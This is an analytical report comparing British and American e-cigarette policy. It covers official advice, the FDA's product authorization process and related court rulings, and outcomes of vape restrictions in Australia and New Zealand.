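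Later advice went further. In 2019 ministers issued an "ultimatum" to the industry to make smoked tobacco obsolete by 2030, with smokers either quitting or moving to products such as vapes. In 2021 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatment, recommended telling smokers interested in e-cigarettes that vaping was probably "substantially less harmful than smoking" but that evidence on long-term harm was lacking. The government's public health office then recommended vapes as a first-line treatment alongside licensed medicines, according to *E-cigarette attitudes and behaviours amongst 15-30-year-olds in the UK*. In 2023 the government added vapes to the catalogs that public bodies buy from and began a scheme to give smokers free starter kits.

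The last of the official evidence reviews appeared in September 2022. King's College London's *Nicotine vaping in England* (2022) gives as the main finding that vaping poses a small fraction of the risks of smoking in the short to medium term, but is not risk-free, particularly for people who have never smoked. The full summary, the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities' *Nicotine vaping in England* (2022), also called for better enforcement of the age limit, because vaping had risen among young people of all ages. It recommended closer oversight of disposable vapes and an investigation of how companies marketed them to young people.

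### What American officials told the public

In December 2016 the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, called youth vaping "a major public health concern". His report, *E-Cigarette Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2016), covers people aged 11 to 24 and generally leaves out research on whether e-cigarettes help adults quit smoking. It applies the precautionary principle, which supports acting against a possible health risk while it is still uncertain. The report concludes that nicotine in any form is unsafe for young people, and suggests raising prices, licensing shops and including vapes in smoke-free laws. British experts promptly disagreed, as Medical Xpress' *E-cigarettes a 'major public health concern'* (2016) reported.

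Seven months later the FDA moved much closer to Britain's position. Its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, announced a plan to lower the nicotine in cigarettes until they were barely addictive or not addictive, while adults who still wanted nicotine could get it from less harmful products. The nicotine reduction was more radical than British policy, which did not aim to make cigarettes nonaddictive. Gottlieb (2017), in *Remarks on the Regulation of Nicotine*, said that the real issue was "the delivery mechanism – not the nicotine itself", though he still preferred that people quit. The FDA also gave e-cigarette makers until August 2022 to apply for permission to stay on the market.

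The conciliatory period lasted little more than a year. On September 12, 2018, Gottlieb said that youth vaping had reached "epidemic proportion" and gave manufacturers 60 days to produce plans to reduce it, Kelleher (2018) reported. On December 18, Murthy's successor, Jerome Adams, officially declared it an epidemic. In *Surgeon General's Advisory on E-cigarette Use Among Youth*, Adams (2018) discussed adult smokers in only one sentence, accepting that switching completely might reduce their risk but noting that most adults who vaped also smoked.

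The CDC had similarly emphasized risks before JUUL became popular. According to Green and colleagues, all five speakers at a public session it hosted on e-cigarettes focused on the possible health risks, and none mentioned that vaping might help disadvantaged groups who smoke heavily.

### Dissent in each country

Opinion was divided within both countries. Martin McKee, who had attacked the 2015 review with Simon Capewell, objected to Green and colleagues' account of Britain. McKee (2016) wrote that many health professionals in Britain had reservations, and cited the British Medical Association. He suggested Australia as a better model because it had reduced adult smoking to below 13 percent without e-cigarettes. Australia's record shows that a country can reduce smoking a great deal without e-cigarettes, but it doesn't show whether e-cigarettes would have reduced it further.

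Green and colleagues conceded that there was no complete consensus, but replied that 12 prominent organizations had backed Public Health England. One was the Faculty of Public Health, the professional body for specialists in Capewell's and McKee's field. It also signed the joint statement published by Public Health England (2016). The best-known British skeptics were therefore individual academics and the Lancet's editors, while most leading institutions sided with Public Health England.

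The division in Britain may also have been smaller than it seemed. Weishaar, Ikegwuonu and colleagues (2019) analyzed 90 submissions to Scottish consultations and 18 interviews. They found that health organizations widely believed they disagreed strongly, but that these organizations agreed on age limits and partly agreed on advertising.

In the United States, Truth Initiative broke with most of its allies in December 2015 by saying that e-cigarettes, "if prudently regulated", held promise for moving smokers to a less harmful product. Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, denied that his organization was "absolutist". In a letter published with McKee's, he wrote that e-cigarettes could benefit public health if they were properly regulated, shown to help smokers quit completely, and marketed only to smokers who could not otherwise stop.

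Myers's stated position was close to the British one, but they differed in practice on what smokers should do while they waited for proof. Myers wanted the FDA to regulate e-cigarettes and manufacturers to show that the products worked first, whereas Public Health England was willing to recommend them on the evidence it had. Green and colleagues answered that many American groups claimed to support harm reduction but in effect endorsed "prohibition by regulation".

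### How the two countries moved closer

Since 2025 Britain has restricted vaping in several steps, most of them under the Tobacco and Vapes Act:

| Date | British measure |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ban on disposable vapes |
| April 29, 2026 | Tobacco and Vapes Act becomes law |
| October 1, 2026 | Duty of £2.20 on every 10 milliliters of vape liquid |
| October 29, 2026 | Ban on selling nicotine-free vapes and nicotine pouches to under-18s, and on giveaways, large discounts and vending machines |
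| January 1, 2027 | Ban on selling tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later |
| June 1, 2027 (intended) | Comprehensive ban on advertising and sponsorship |

More restrictions are likely. The Department of Health and Social Care's consultation *Tobacco and vapes* (2026), which ran from July 10 to October 2, 2026, covered plain packaging, the look of devices and where shops may display them. The government has also consulted on restricting flavors and creating vape-free places, and has not yet announced its decisions.

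The October sales rules closed a loophole, noted in the 2022 review, that let companies give free samples to people of any age. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026) presented the ban on adults buying vapes for children as new. According to the 2022 review, buying nicotine vapes for under-18s was already illegal in England, so the change there mainly affects other products.

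Young (2026) reported in *Vape duty stamps to appear on packs as new excise regime begins* that the Treasury expects the new duty to raise more than £550 million a year by 2030–31. The duty adds 44 pence to the price of a two-milliliter pod if the maker passes on the full cost. The rate is the same for all nicotine strengths, so someone who uses 5-milligram liquid pays four times as much duty for the same amount of nicotine as someone who uses the legal maximum of 20 milligrams. Ministers want vaping to be less affordable for young people and nonsmokers, but smokers who switch will pay the duty too. Tobacco duty rose at the same time, which preserves some of the financial reason to switch.

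British law still treats smoking and vaping very differently. Someone born in 2009 will never be able to buy cigarettes legally, but can buy vapes at 18. Stop-smoking services can still supply vapes, and officials still tell smokers that vaping is less harmful, though they now speak of it less favourably. In *Under-18 sales ban on nicotine products and all vapes*, England's Chief Medical Officer, Whitty (2026), said that vaping "is considered safer than smoking, but that is a low bar" and that its long-term effects on today's children were "unlikely to be good".

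The United States moved the other way. On May 5, 2026, the FDA (2026) authorized four vapes from Glas, including the first fruit flavors it had allowed. Bret Koplow, the acting head of its tobacco center, said technology to keep teenagers from using a device held promise for products that could benefit adult smokers, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Tobacco Chief Touts Progress After Clearing Flavored E-Cigs* (2026). Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) reported that the agency promised in September to simplify its approval process.

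American health groups mostly did not change their minds. The American Lung Association campaigned against the May decision, pointing out that 62 percent of young vapers used fruit flavors. Separate FDA guidance that month, which could let more unauthorized vapes and pouches onto the market, surprised some of the agency's senior tobacco officials, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).

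### Traditions in drug policy

Green and colleagues traced the difference between the two countries to 1926. That year the British government's Rolleston Committee concluded that drug addiction was an illness, and that doctors could sometimes treat it with small doses of the drug to prevent withdrawal. When AIDS reached Britain in the 1980s, the first official report on HIV among people who injected drugs encouraged safer ways of using drugs. The United States, by contrast, tightly controlled narcotics for decades and refused to supply them to addicts as treatment.

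The later part of this history is convincing. Michael Russell, working at the Maudsley in the 1970s, applied similar ideas to smoking, and ASH and the Royal College of Physicians took them up well before most smokers had seen an e-cigarette. Russell's ideas resemble the Rolleston Committee's, but the committee's influence on him has not been demonstrated.

Accepting harm reduction for other drugs also doesn't reliably lead to accepting vaping. McKee cited Australia's drug strategy, which includes harm reduction, as a success, yet *Examining the sources of evidence in e-cigarette policy recommendations* classed Australia with WHO and the United States as precautionary on e-cigarettes. McKee had chaired a health committee for the Open Society Foundations, which fund harm reduction for narcotics. Britain banned the sale of snus in the early 1990s, while American shops went on selling it. If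 a general national tradition decided these questions, Britain would have allowed snus and the United States would have banned it.

Recent events weaken the explanation further, because century-old traditions cannot account for both countries changing course within a few years. The traditions may still help explain why British officials kept recommending vapes to smokers while restricting sales to everyone else.

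### Who pays for smoking

The cost of treating smokers does not by itself explain the disagreement, because governments on both sides of it bore that cost. The NHS treats smokers at public expense, so the British government saves money when they quit. The 2016 joint statement mentioned that smoking costs the NHS and society billions of pounds a year. In the United States, Gottlieb put the direct and indirect costs of tobacco-related illness at about $300 billion a year, and federal and state governments pay a good part of the medical bill through Medicare and Medicaid. Australia also has public health insurance, but it took a precautionary approach.

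A national health service probably matters more because it makes a policy easier to carry out. NICE can issue the same advice to the whole service, and local clinics can hand out vapes along with counseling. The English trial that found e-cigarettes more effective than nicotine replacement therapy took place in such clinics, so British officials had evidence from the setting where they planned to use the products. These arrangements have not changed since 2025, so they cannot explain why Britain became stricter.

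### Nicotine limits and advertising rules

British officials could also feel safer recommending vapes because British law controlled the products more tightly than American law did. Since May 2016 makers have had to notify the medicines regulator before selling a nicotine vape, and rules that originated in the EU limit nicotine to 20 milligrams per milliliter, about a third the strength of JUUL's American pods. The 2022 review found that British rules had also limited exposure to vape marketing, compared with the United States and Canada.

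These rules cannot fully explain the original split. Public Health England endorsed e-cigarettes nine months before the rules took effect, although the EU had agreed on them in 2014 and officials knew they were coming. The American report of 2016 came out before JUUL was popular. The rules better explain why Britain had no teenage vaping boom in 2018 and 2019, when the United States did.

Even the explanation based on Britain's nicotine limit looks weaker now. Among British 11- to 18-year-olds, vaping rose from 4.0 percent in 2021 to 8.6 percent in 2022 with the limit in force, and the share of young vapers who used disposables rose from 7.8 to 52.8 percent. Poor enforcement may be partly to blame. A Scottish project that checked disposables in late 2021 found that makers had not notified the regulator of most of them and that many exceeded the limit. Meanwhile, American teenage vaping fell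 steeply after 2019 without a national limit on nicotine strength. A limit may still help, but it evidently isn't enough to prevent a rise in teenage vaping, and vaping can fall without one.

### Teenage vaping

The two countries also faced different levels of youth vaping. In 2015, 16.0 percent of American high-school students vaped, while in Britain only 7.7 percent of 11- to 18-year-olds either vaped or smoked. The British figure is lower partly because it includes younger children, but the difference was probably still large.

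Official policy has also tended to follow the trend in teenage vaping. The American figures in this table cover high-school students, and the British figures cover 11- to 17-year-olds.

| Date | Official action | Trend in teenage vaping |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | US Surgeon General raises the alarm | Up from 1.5 percent (2011) to 16.0 percent (2015) |
| July 2017 | FDA gives e-cigarette makers more time | Down from 16.0 percent (2015) to 11.7 percent (2017) |
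| September 2018 | FDA declares an epidemic | Up from 11.7 percent (2017) to 20.8 percent (2018) |
| January 2024 | Britain announces its ban on disposables | Up from 3.2 percent (2021) to 7.6 percent (2023) |
| May 2026 | FDA authorizes fruit flavors | Down from 27.5 percent (2019) to 7.8 percent (2024) |

The FDA's change of position in 2018 is the strongest sign that teenage vaping influenced the American view. Over the previous 14 months, Gottlieb had remained commissioner and American drug policy and the health system had changed little, but teenage vaping had nearly doubled.

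The FDA kept rejecting fruit flavors for years after teenage vaping began to fall. The Associated Press reported in *FDA Announces Its First OK of Fruit-Flavored e-Cigarettes for Adults* that the agency accepted them after months of appeals to President Trump from the vaping industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After the FDA spent years rejecting over flavored vape products* that Trump had reportedly pressed the commissioner to allow them. Falling teenage use made the decision easier to defend, but lobbying may well have determined its timing.

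Teenage vaping also doesn't explain why British and American officials advise smokers differently. The rates in the two countries are now similar, at 5.2 percent of American middle- and high-school students in 2025 and 6.4 percent of British 11- to 17-year-olds in 2026. British officials still recommend vapes to smokers, as they did when far fewer teenagers vaped.

### Starting from the smoker or the child

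Fairchild, Bayer and Green thought the deeper disagreement was about whom to protect first. In *The Real Reason Why E-Cigarettes Can't Help More American Smokers*, they put the question as "Whose risk matters?" British organizations concentrated on smokers, who were in immediate and certain danger, while American agencies concentrated on young people and nonsmokers, for whom an e-cigarette can only add risk.

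The earlier population sum shows how much this choice matters. In its first example, 100 smokers who switch gain 95 units of health, while 200 new vapers, 10 of whom go on to smoke, lose 19.5. People who agree on all these numbers will still want to promote vaping if they count only the smokers, and to stop it if they count only the new vapers. The Surgeon General's 2016 report came close to counting only the new vapers, because it mostly left out research on adult quitting. That scope was reasonable for a report about young people, but it made the report a poor basis for deciding policy for everyone.

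The US National Academies and Public Health England published reviews of e-cigarettes within weeks of each other in early 2018, so differences in the available evidence can hardly explain why their conclusions about policy were very different. *The e-cigarette debate* (Fairchild, Bayer and Lee, 2019) attributed the disagreement to what each organization saw as the central challenge posed by e-cigarettes.

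This explanation fits the official documents best, but it doesn't explain why American authorities began with the risk to children. Higher rates of teenage vaping in the United States are probably part of the reason. Habit may be another part, since Surgeons General had already devoted reports to youth tobacco use in 1994 and 2012. The emphasis has since shifted in both countries. British ministers now justify most new restrictions by the need to protect children, and the FDA defends fruit-flavored vapes as an option for adult smokers.

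The two countries still differ in how they address teenagers and smokers together. When teenage vaping rose in the United States, Adams issued a national warning that barely mentioned smokers. The British government responded to a similar rise by restricting sales while continuing to repeat its advice to smokers. By June 2025, however, only 18.7 percent of smokers there believed that vaping was less harmful than smoking.

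## How the FDA decides which e-cigarettes may be sold

When the FDA decides whether a company may sell an e-cigarette, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires it to weigh the risks and benefits "to the population as a whole", including people who don't use tobacco. The agency therefore can't consider only smokers or only teenagers. Companies have applied to sell millions of products under this test, and the FDA has authorized very few, but most of the vapes that Americans buy are unauthorized.

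### The public health test

A company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must show that allowing it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025), the FDA considers how likely existing users are to stop using tobacco products and how likely nonusers are to start. The agency must refuse permission if the company fails to make its case, so missing evidence counts against the product.

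The test resembles the population sum described earlier, but Congress did not say how many new teenage users would cancel out one smoker who quits. When the FDA proposed to regulate e-cigarettes in 2014, it wrote that their net effect could be positive if few young people started and many smokers quit. It could be negative if many young people started, few smokers quit, or many people both smoked and vaped. The Fifth Circuit quoted this statement in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). The law treats anything that contains nicotine as a tobacco product, so a smoker who switches to vaping is still using a tobacco product, but the FDA counts complete switching as a benefit.

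Only new tobacco products have to pass the FDA's test, and a product is new if it was not on the American market as of February 15, 2007. Nearly all e-cigarettes count as new because they had barely reached the United States by then. Cigarettes already on sale could stay on the market. No ordinary cigarette could plausibly pass the test, but companies can introduce new ones without passing it by showing that they are substantially equivalent to older ones.

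### From application to decision

The maker files a premarket tobacco product application (PMTA), and each flavor and nicotine strength generally counts as a separate product. FDA staff first check that the application has all the required parts, and then that it contains enough information to review. Scientists assess the ingredients, the aerosol, the manufacturing, the health risks and any studies of who is likely to use the product. They can ask the company for more data. The agency then issues either a marketing order, which allows sales, or a denial order.

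The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide, but many reviews have taken years. If the agency denies an application, the company can apply again or challenge the denial in a federal appeals court. A company that receives a marketing order must keep reporting to the agency, which can later withdraw the order. A marketing order does not mean the product is safe or that the FDA has approved it as a treatment for smoking.

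### Six million applications

The 2009 law covered cigarettes and smokeless tobacco but let the FDA add other products, and in 2016 the agency added e-cigarettes. It gave the makers of e-cigarettes already on sale time to apply for authorization, and in 2017 it extended their deadline to 2022. Pediatricians and health groups sued, and a federal court in Maryland moved the deadline up to 2020. By September 9, 2020, companies had applied to sell more than six million products.

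Reviewers could not examine every application in depth. In July 2021 the FDA told them in an internal memo that an application would probably fail if it lacked a randomized trial or a study that followed users over time. The agency replaced the memo a month later and agreed to consider other evidence. But that evidence still had to show how many users of the flavored product switched from cigarettes or cut down, compared with users of a tobacco-flavored one.

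The FDA uses this comparison because tobacco-flavored vapes can also help smokers, and few teenagers want them. A fruit flavor therefore has to offer adults an extra benefit that makes up for its appeal to teenagers. In the first example of the population sum, the 200 new vapers lost 19.5 units of health. If a fruit flavor attracted that many teenagers, it would have to persuade about 21 more smokers to switch than the tobacco flavor does.

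This requirement makes sense in principle, but meeting it is expensive. If 20 percent of smokers switched to e-cigarettes when offered a tobacco flavor and 23 percent when offered a fruit flavor, a trial would need about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. NicQuid, a small maker of vape liquids, submitted surveys that had not tested its own products, and the FDA refused its application in May 2024.

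The FDA has refused more than 1.2 million flavored products, according to figures that NicQuid and other companies gave the Fifth Circuit. By May 2026 it had authorized 45 e-cigarette products of any kind. The low approval rate exaggerates how strict the FDA was, because a company could easily file for hundreds of combinations of flavor and strength without good evidence for any of them. But 45 products is still very few for a market of this size.

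### What the courts decided

Two companies that sold liquids with names such as "Jimmy the Juice Peachy Strawberry" argued that the FDA had told them to expect one standard and then applied another. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed and called the change a "regulatory switcheroo". On April 2, 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned most of that decision. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the agency had seemed "unable or unwilling" to say clearly what it wanted, but found its refusals to authorize the products consistent enough with its guidance, as Howe reported in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*.

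The FDA had also told companies that their plans for keeping vapes away from young people were critical, but then did not consider them. The justices sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to decide whether this mistake mattered. They ruled on whether the FDA had treated applicants lawfully and did not decide whether flavored vapes help smokers. They also left open whether the agency should have adopted the flavor comparison as a formal rule, which would have required it to publish a draft and invite comments.

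The Fifth Circuit answered that question on August 19, 2026, when a three-judge panel threw out the FDA's refusal of NicQuid's products. The panel found that the FDA had applied the comparison so uniformly that it was a binding rule and "a de facto ban", adopted without the required public comment. The agency can still use the comparison if it follows the proper procedure. But that same month, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, found that the FDA had adopted the comparison properly, according to Mealey's' *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored Products* (2026).

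Companies can often choose a more favorable court. In a second case in 2025, the Supreme Court allowed shops as well as manufacturers to challenge FDA refusals. NicQuid, for example, is based outside the Fifth Circuit's territory but sued there with a Texas retailer.

### JUUL's refusal and authorization

In June 2022 the FDA ordered JUUL off the market because it considered the company's toxicology data insufficient and partly contradictory. A court blocked the order the next day. The agency soon suspended it, and JUUL stayed on sale while the review continued.

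In July 2025 the FDA authorized JUUL with tobacco and menthol pods. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the agency's memo ran to more than 90 pages and drew on research involving 50,000 people. The company had shown that adults who used menthol pods were significantly more likely to quit or cut down on cigarettes than those who used tobacco pods. JUUL had been on sale for ten years by then, so the review came too late to prevent the rise in teenage vaping that made the product notorious.

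### Fruit flavors and a phone lock

On May 5, 2026, the FDA authorized four pods from Glas: two menthols, a mango and a blueberry. Users must verify their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone. The device stops working when separated from the phone, and the app checks at random that the registered user is the one vaping. According to the FDA, most adults aged 21 and over completed the age check in the company's tests, and younger people could not. The agency said effective age checks were now an additional way for a flavored product to qualify.

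The FDA usually publishes its reasons immediately, but this time it took more than a month to post a memo of only six pages. In a three-month study, smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to switch completely, but the mango and blueberry flavors had no statistically significant advantage over tobacco flavor. According to Perrone, the FDA reasoned in the memo that these flavors did not have to offer adults an extra benefit because the phone lock made teenage use unlikely.

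This reasoning fits the legal test. If the lock kept out nine in ten of the 200 teenagers in the earlier example, the fruit flavor would need only about two extra switchers to pass, instead of 21. But the decision depends almost entirely on the lock, and tests before launch cannot show how well it will work once many teenagers try to get around it. The FDA has ordered Glas to measure this and report the results.

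The study also doesn't rule out that fruit flavors are better for adults. The memo left out how many smokers took part, and a small study could easily miss a modest advantage. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *FDA's Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026) argued that the risks were clearly too high to meet the legal standard. The decision was also hard to reconcile with the agency's recent guidance, which warned that fruit and dessert flavors would face "a high evidentiary burden".

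Political appointees influenced the outcome both for and against Glas. The company applied in 2021, and the FDA at first rejected the application, according to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026). In February 2026 agency scientists signed off on several of the flavors, but a senior official who reported to the commissioner, Marty Makary, blocked them. The FDA authorized the fruit flavors in Makary's last full week in office. Lobbying may have affected the timing, but the agency's scientists had supported at least some of the products months earlier.

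### Selling before the review ends

That same month the FDA announced that it would not prioritize action against certain unauthorized vapes and nicotine pouches if their makers had applications under review. Some companies can therefore launch products before the agency has decided on them. Two staff members told the Associated Press that the agency had not consulted some of the officials who enforce its vaping rules, and that they learned of the policy the night before it came out.

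Mitch Zeller, who ran the tobacco center until 2022, wondered whether the experts had opposed the policy and "were ordered to do it anyway". His criticism carries weight because he had long accepted that nicotine products differ in risk. The FDA also skipped the usual public comment period when it relaxed enforcement, as it had when it made its flavor standard strict.

On July 14 the American Academy of Pediatrics, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Truth Initiative and others sued in Maryland over the policy, according to Reuters' *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products* (2026). Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reported that the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavored liquids, later asked the court to let it help defend the policy, saying a reversal could push its products off the shelves.

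On August 28 the FDA authorized an updated device, Juul2, with tobacco and menthol pods. Its age-checking app offers much weaker protection than Glas's because locking the device is optional, but the agency gave more weight to smokers switching to the device. After six weeks, 19.9 to 34.6 percent of people using the tobacco pods had stopped smoking, as had 28.4 to 49.3 percent of those using menthol, according to Clearing the Air's *FDA authorises JUUL2 as second vape with age-gating technology* (2026). These rates are not directly comparable with the much lower rate of about 10 percent in the Cochrane review, which counts only people who have quit for at least six months, since many relapse before then. Juul now plans to apply to sell other flavors, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026).

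### The illicit market

Products without FDA authorization made up 86.3 percent of the American e-cigarette market in late 2024, according to Truth Initiative's *U.S. retail sales data show 86% of e-cigarette sales are for illegal products*. This estimate, which people still quote, is probably too high now for the stores it covered, because the FDA has since authorized JUUL, one of the best-selling brands. According to NAQC's *New E-cigarette Sales Data from CDC Foundation's Monitoring Tobacco Project* (2026), Americans bought 6,957 different e-cigarette products in the six months to March 22, 2026. The FDA had authorized only about 40 at the time.

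Chinese-owned brands of disposable vapes dominate the market. After the government cracked down on imports, some makers apparently moved production to the United States, where authorities found an illegal factory in October, according to AsiaOne's *Authorities raid factory making illegal Chinese vapes in the US* (2026).

The FDA contributed to the problem by concentrating in 2020 on flavored cartridges like JUUL's. Many young people then moved to disposables in the same flavors. Punishing shops has also become harder. On June 30, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the agency's fine against a retailer, ruling that it violated the constitutional right to a jury trial (Dickos, 2026, *Barn-Burned*).

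### Protecting teenagers or protecting cigarettes

One argument that the system protected teenagers is that JUUL became popular before anyone had reviewed it. By refusing to authorize fruit flavors, the FDA kept law-abiding companies from selling them nationwide. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Data Highlight Role of Flavors in Driving E-Cigarette Use among Youth* (2026) argued that authorizing more flavored products would be a serious mistake, because flavors are a major reason young people vape. High-school vaping fell by more than two-thirds between 2019 and 2024, and the FDA has pointed out that the decline coincided with tougher enforcement.

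Former senator Richard Burr, who represented North Carolina, the largest tobacco-producing state, argued the opposite in *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them* (2026), writing that slow reviews left smokers to choose between cigarettes and the black market. The law strengthens this complaint because it lets the most dangerous products stay on sale without review while their replacements wait for permission.

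The cost of applying has also favored large companies. All 34 products the FDA had authorized by late 2024 were NJOY, Vuse or Logic vapes, and cigarette companies now own all three brands. Even so, subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds have accused the agency of breaking the law by letting reviews run years past the deadline while illegal Chinese products flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

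The illicit market weakens both cases. Teenagers could still get fruit-flavored vapes, so the refusals can explain only part of the fall in youth vaping. Smokers could too, so the FDA mostly deprived them of legal products that someone had checked, not of all vapes. That loss still matters because doctors can hardly recommend illegal products, and nobody reliably controls what is in them.

Putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer is defensible, given what happened with light cigarettes and JUUL. The FDA's worse failures were taking years to decide, changing its requirements as it went, and doing too little about sellers who never applied. A company that ignored the process could sell fruit flavors for years without the risk of refusal that applicants faced.

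Some supporters of harm reduction want to simplify the process rather than abolish it. Cliff Douglas, a veteran of American tobacco control, said that reform could be a "welcome correction" if it gave lower-risk products backed by good evidence a predictable route to market, according to 2Firsts' *Cliff Douglas* (2026). R Street Institute's *Making It Easier to Leave Cigarettes Behind* (2026) proposed judging any reform by whether it helps adults give up cigarettes without making it easier for young people and nonusers to start. Authorizing more products or reviewing them faster would not be enough to meet that standard. The FDA would also have to remove unauthorized vapes from shops, or teenagers could avoid a phone lock by buying a product without one.

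## Bans, prescriptions and open markets in other countries

Australia restricts legal vape sales more tightly than the United States does, and illegal sellers supply an even larger share of its market. Only pharmacies may sell vapes there, but Clearing the Air's *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026) cites an official estimate that 95.7 percent of sales are illegal. New Zealand lets shops sell vapes, while India, Brazil and Vietnam ban them.

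| Country | Rule on e-cigarettes | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Sale only in pharmacies | July 2024 |
| New Zealand | Regulated sale in shops, alongside a national smoke-free goal | 2020 |
| India | Ban | 2019 |
| Brazil | Ban | 2009 |
| Vietnam | Ban, which also covers heated tobacco | 2025 |

### Australia's pharmacy rule

Before July 2024 Australians needed a prescription to buy nicotine vapes legally, though general shops could sell nicotine-free ones. A new law then limited sales of all vapes to pharmacies. The Greens negotiated late amendments that dropped the prescription requirement for adults from October 1, 2024 (Freeman, 2024). The medicines regulator, the TGA, sets a limit of 20 milligrams of nicotine per milliliter, the same as Britain's. Customers must talk to the pharmacist, can buy only a month's supply, and can choose only tobacco, mint or menthol flavor.

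Many pharmacists did not want to sell vapes. The Pharmacy Guild of Australia objected that the regulator had not approved the products. Tasmania did not adopt the change allowing sales without a prescription.

A national survey in the second half of 2025 covered more than 17,500 people aged 14 and over. The table draws on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Daily smoking rates have fallen over the past 20 years*, The Medical Republic's *Smoking hits record low* (2026) and a blog post by Chapman (2026), a veteran Australian tobacco control researcher who supports the restrictions.

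| Measure | 2022–23 (percent) | 2025 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily smoking, age 14 and over | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Daily vaping, age 14 and over | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Any current vaping, age 14 and over | 7 | 6 |
| Any current vaping, age 18 to 24 | 20.6 | 14 |
| Any current vaping, age 14 to 17 | 9.7 | 6.4 |
| Smokers who recently used illicit tobacco | 16.7 | 34 |

The health minister, Mark Butler, credited the new law. Researchers made the same case in the University of Sydney's *New data shows just 5.6 percent of Australians now smoke daily* (2026), and pointed out that smoking among 18- to 24-year-olds had also fallen, to 6.1 percent. Critics had predicted that restrictions would instead push young people toward cigarettes, as several American studies of age limits and taxes had found. But young Australians could still easily buy illegal vapes, so the survey provides little evidence of what they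 would do if vapes became hard to get.

Most of the fall in vaping was among casual users. Between the two surveys, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who vaped less than daily fell from 11.3 to 5.8 percent, while the share who vaped daily fell only from 9.3 to 8.3 percent. A law that made vapes less convenient to buy would plausibly have this effect, since dependent users will go to more trouble to get them. But the pattern could also appear if vaping were simply going out of fashion, and teenage vaping also fell steeply in the United States, which has no pharmacy rule.

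### More nicotine but fewer smokers

The survey is hard to reconcile with measurements of nicotine in Australia's wastewater. The Australian Bureau of Statistics used these measurements to estimate nicotine consumption, then compared it with legal sales. Shteyman reported in *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market* that the illegal share of all nicotine rose from 12 percent in 2017 to 80 percent in 2025. Total consumption rose 40 percent while the population grew 14 percent, so the average Australian took in about 23 percent more nicotine. The bureau calls these estimates experimental.

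An earlier study, *National Wastewater Surveillance of Illicit Tobacco and Vaping Use Trends in Australia*, found that total nicotine consumption was stable in major cities and falling elsewhere between 2017 and 2023, though illicit tobacco use rose from 1,350 to 3,400 tons.

Chapman argues that the bureau's figures and the survey can both be right, because wastewater testing measures how much nicotine people take in and the survey counts how many people use it. The remaining users may be taking in more from stronger vapes, nicotine pouches and cheap cigarettes. Daily smokers and daily vapers made up 11.8 percent of the population in 2022–23 and 9.2 percent in 2025, counting people who do both twice. Even if nicotine consumption per head had only stayed level between the surveys, the average daily user would have had to take in about 28 percent more. That is a large increase, because smokers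 tend to keep their nicotine intake at the level they are used to.

Alternatively, people who buy illegal products may hide their habit from interviewers. Chapman finds this implausible, because the authorities don't prosecute people for possessing small amounts, and a third of the smokers in the survey admitted using illicit tobacco. Concealment could also produce a false decline only if it had become more common since 2022–23. Smoking has therefore probably fallen, but perhaps by less than the survey's estimate.

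### New Zealand's open market

New Zealand made the opposite choice and has about the same smoking rate as Australia. In Chapman's table, 8.3 percent of New Zealanders aged 15 and over smoked in 2024–25, compared with 7.8 percent of Australians aged 14 and over in 2025. But 13.8 percent of New Zealanders vaped, more than twice the Australian rate of 6.0 percent.

Filter's *“Ugly” COP11 Attacks THR, But Nations Avert Worst Damage* gives a lower smoking rate for New Zealand, 6.8 percent, apparently because it counts only daily smokers. The rate was 16.4 percent a little over a decade earlier. Filter, which supports vaping, adds that youth smoking has almost disappeared. New Zealand's government attributes the faster decline since 2019 to harm reduction.

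The comparison between Australia and New Zealand is awkward for both camps. New Zealand allows legal sale but isn't well ahead of Australia in getting people off cigarettes, which suggests that legal sale isn't the main cause of quitting. Tight restriction doesn't easily explain Australia's success either, because almost all its vapes come from illegal sellers. Australian smokers may have switched to illegal vapes much as New Zealanders switched to legal ones. In that case, the two policies differed less in how many smokers could get a vape than in who sold it and whether anyone had checked its contents.

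Whether New Zealand's extra vaping is a cost depends on how many of the vapers used to smoke.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing a country's smoking rate before and after a vaping law can give a misleading estimate of the law's effect, and Australia shows several ways this can happen.

Australia also raised its tobacco duty by 112 percent between 2017 and 2025, and the price of a typical pack of 20 reached A$42.99, of which A$30.57 was tax. High prices lead some smokers to quit and others to buy from criminals, so prices could explain part of the fall in smoking and much of the illegal cigarette trade. The pharmacy rule contributed more to the illegal vape trade than tobacco duty did, partly because it made any vape sale in an ordinary shop illegal.

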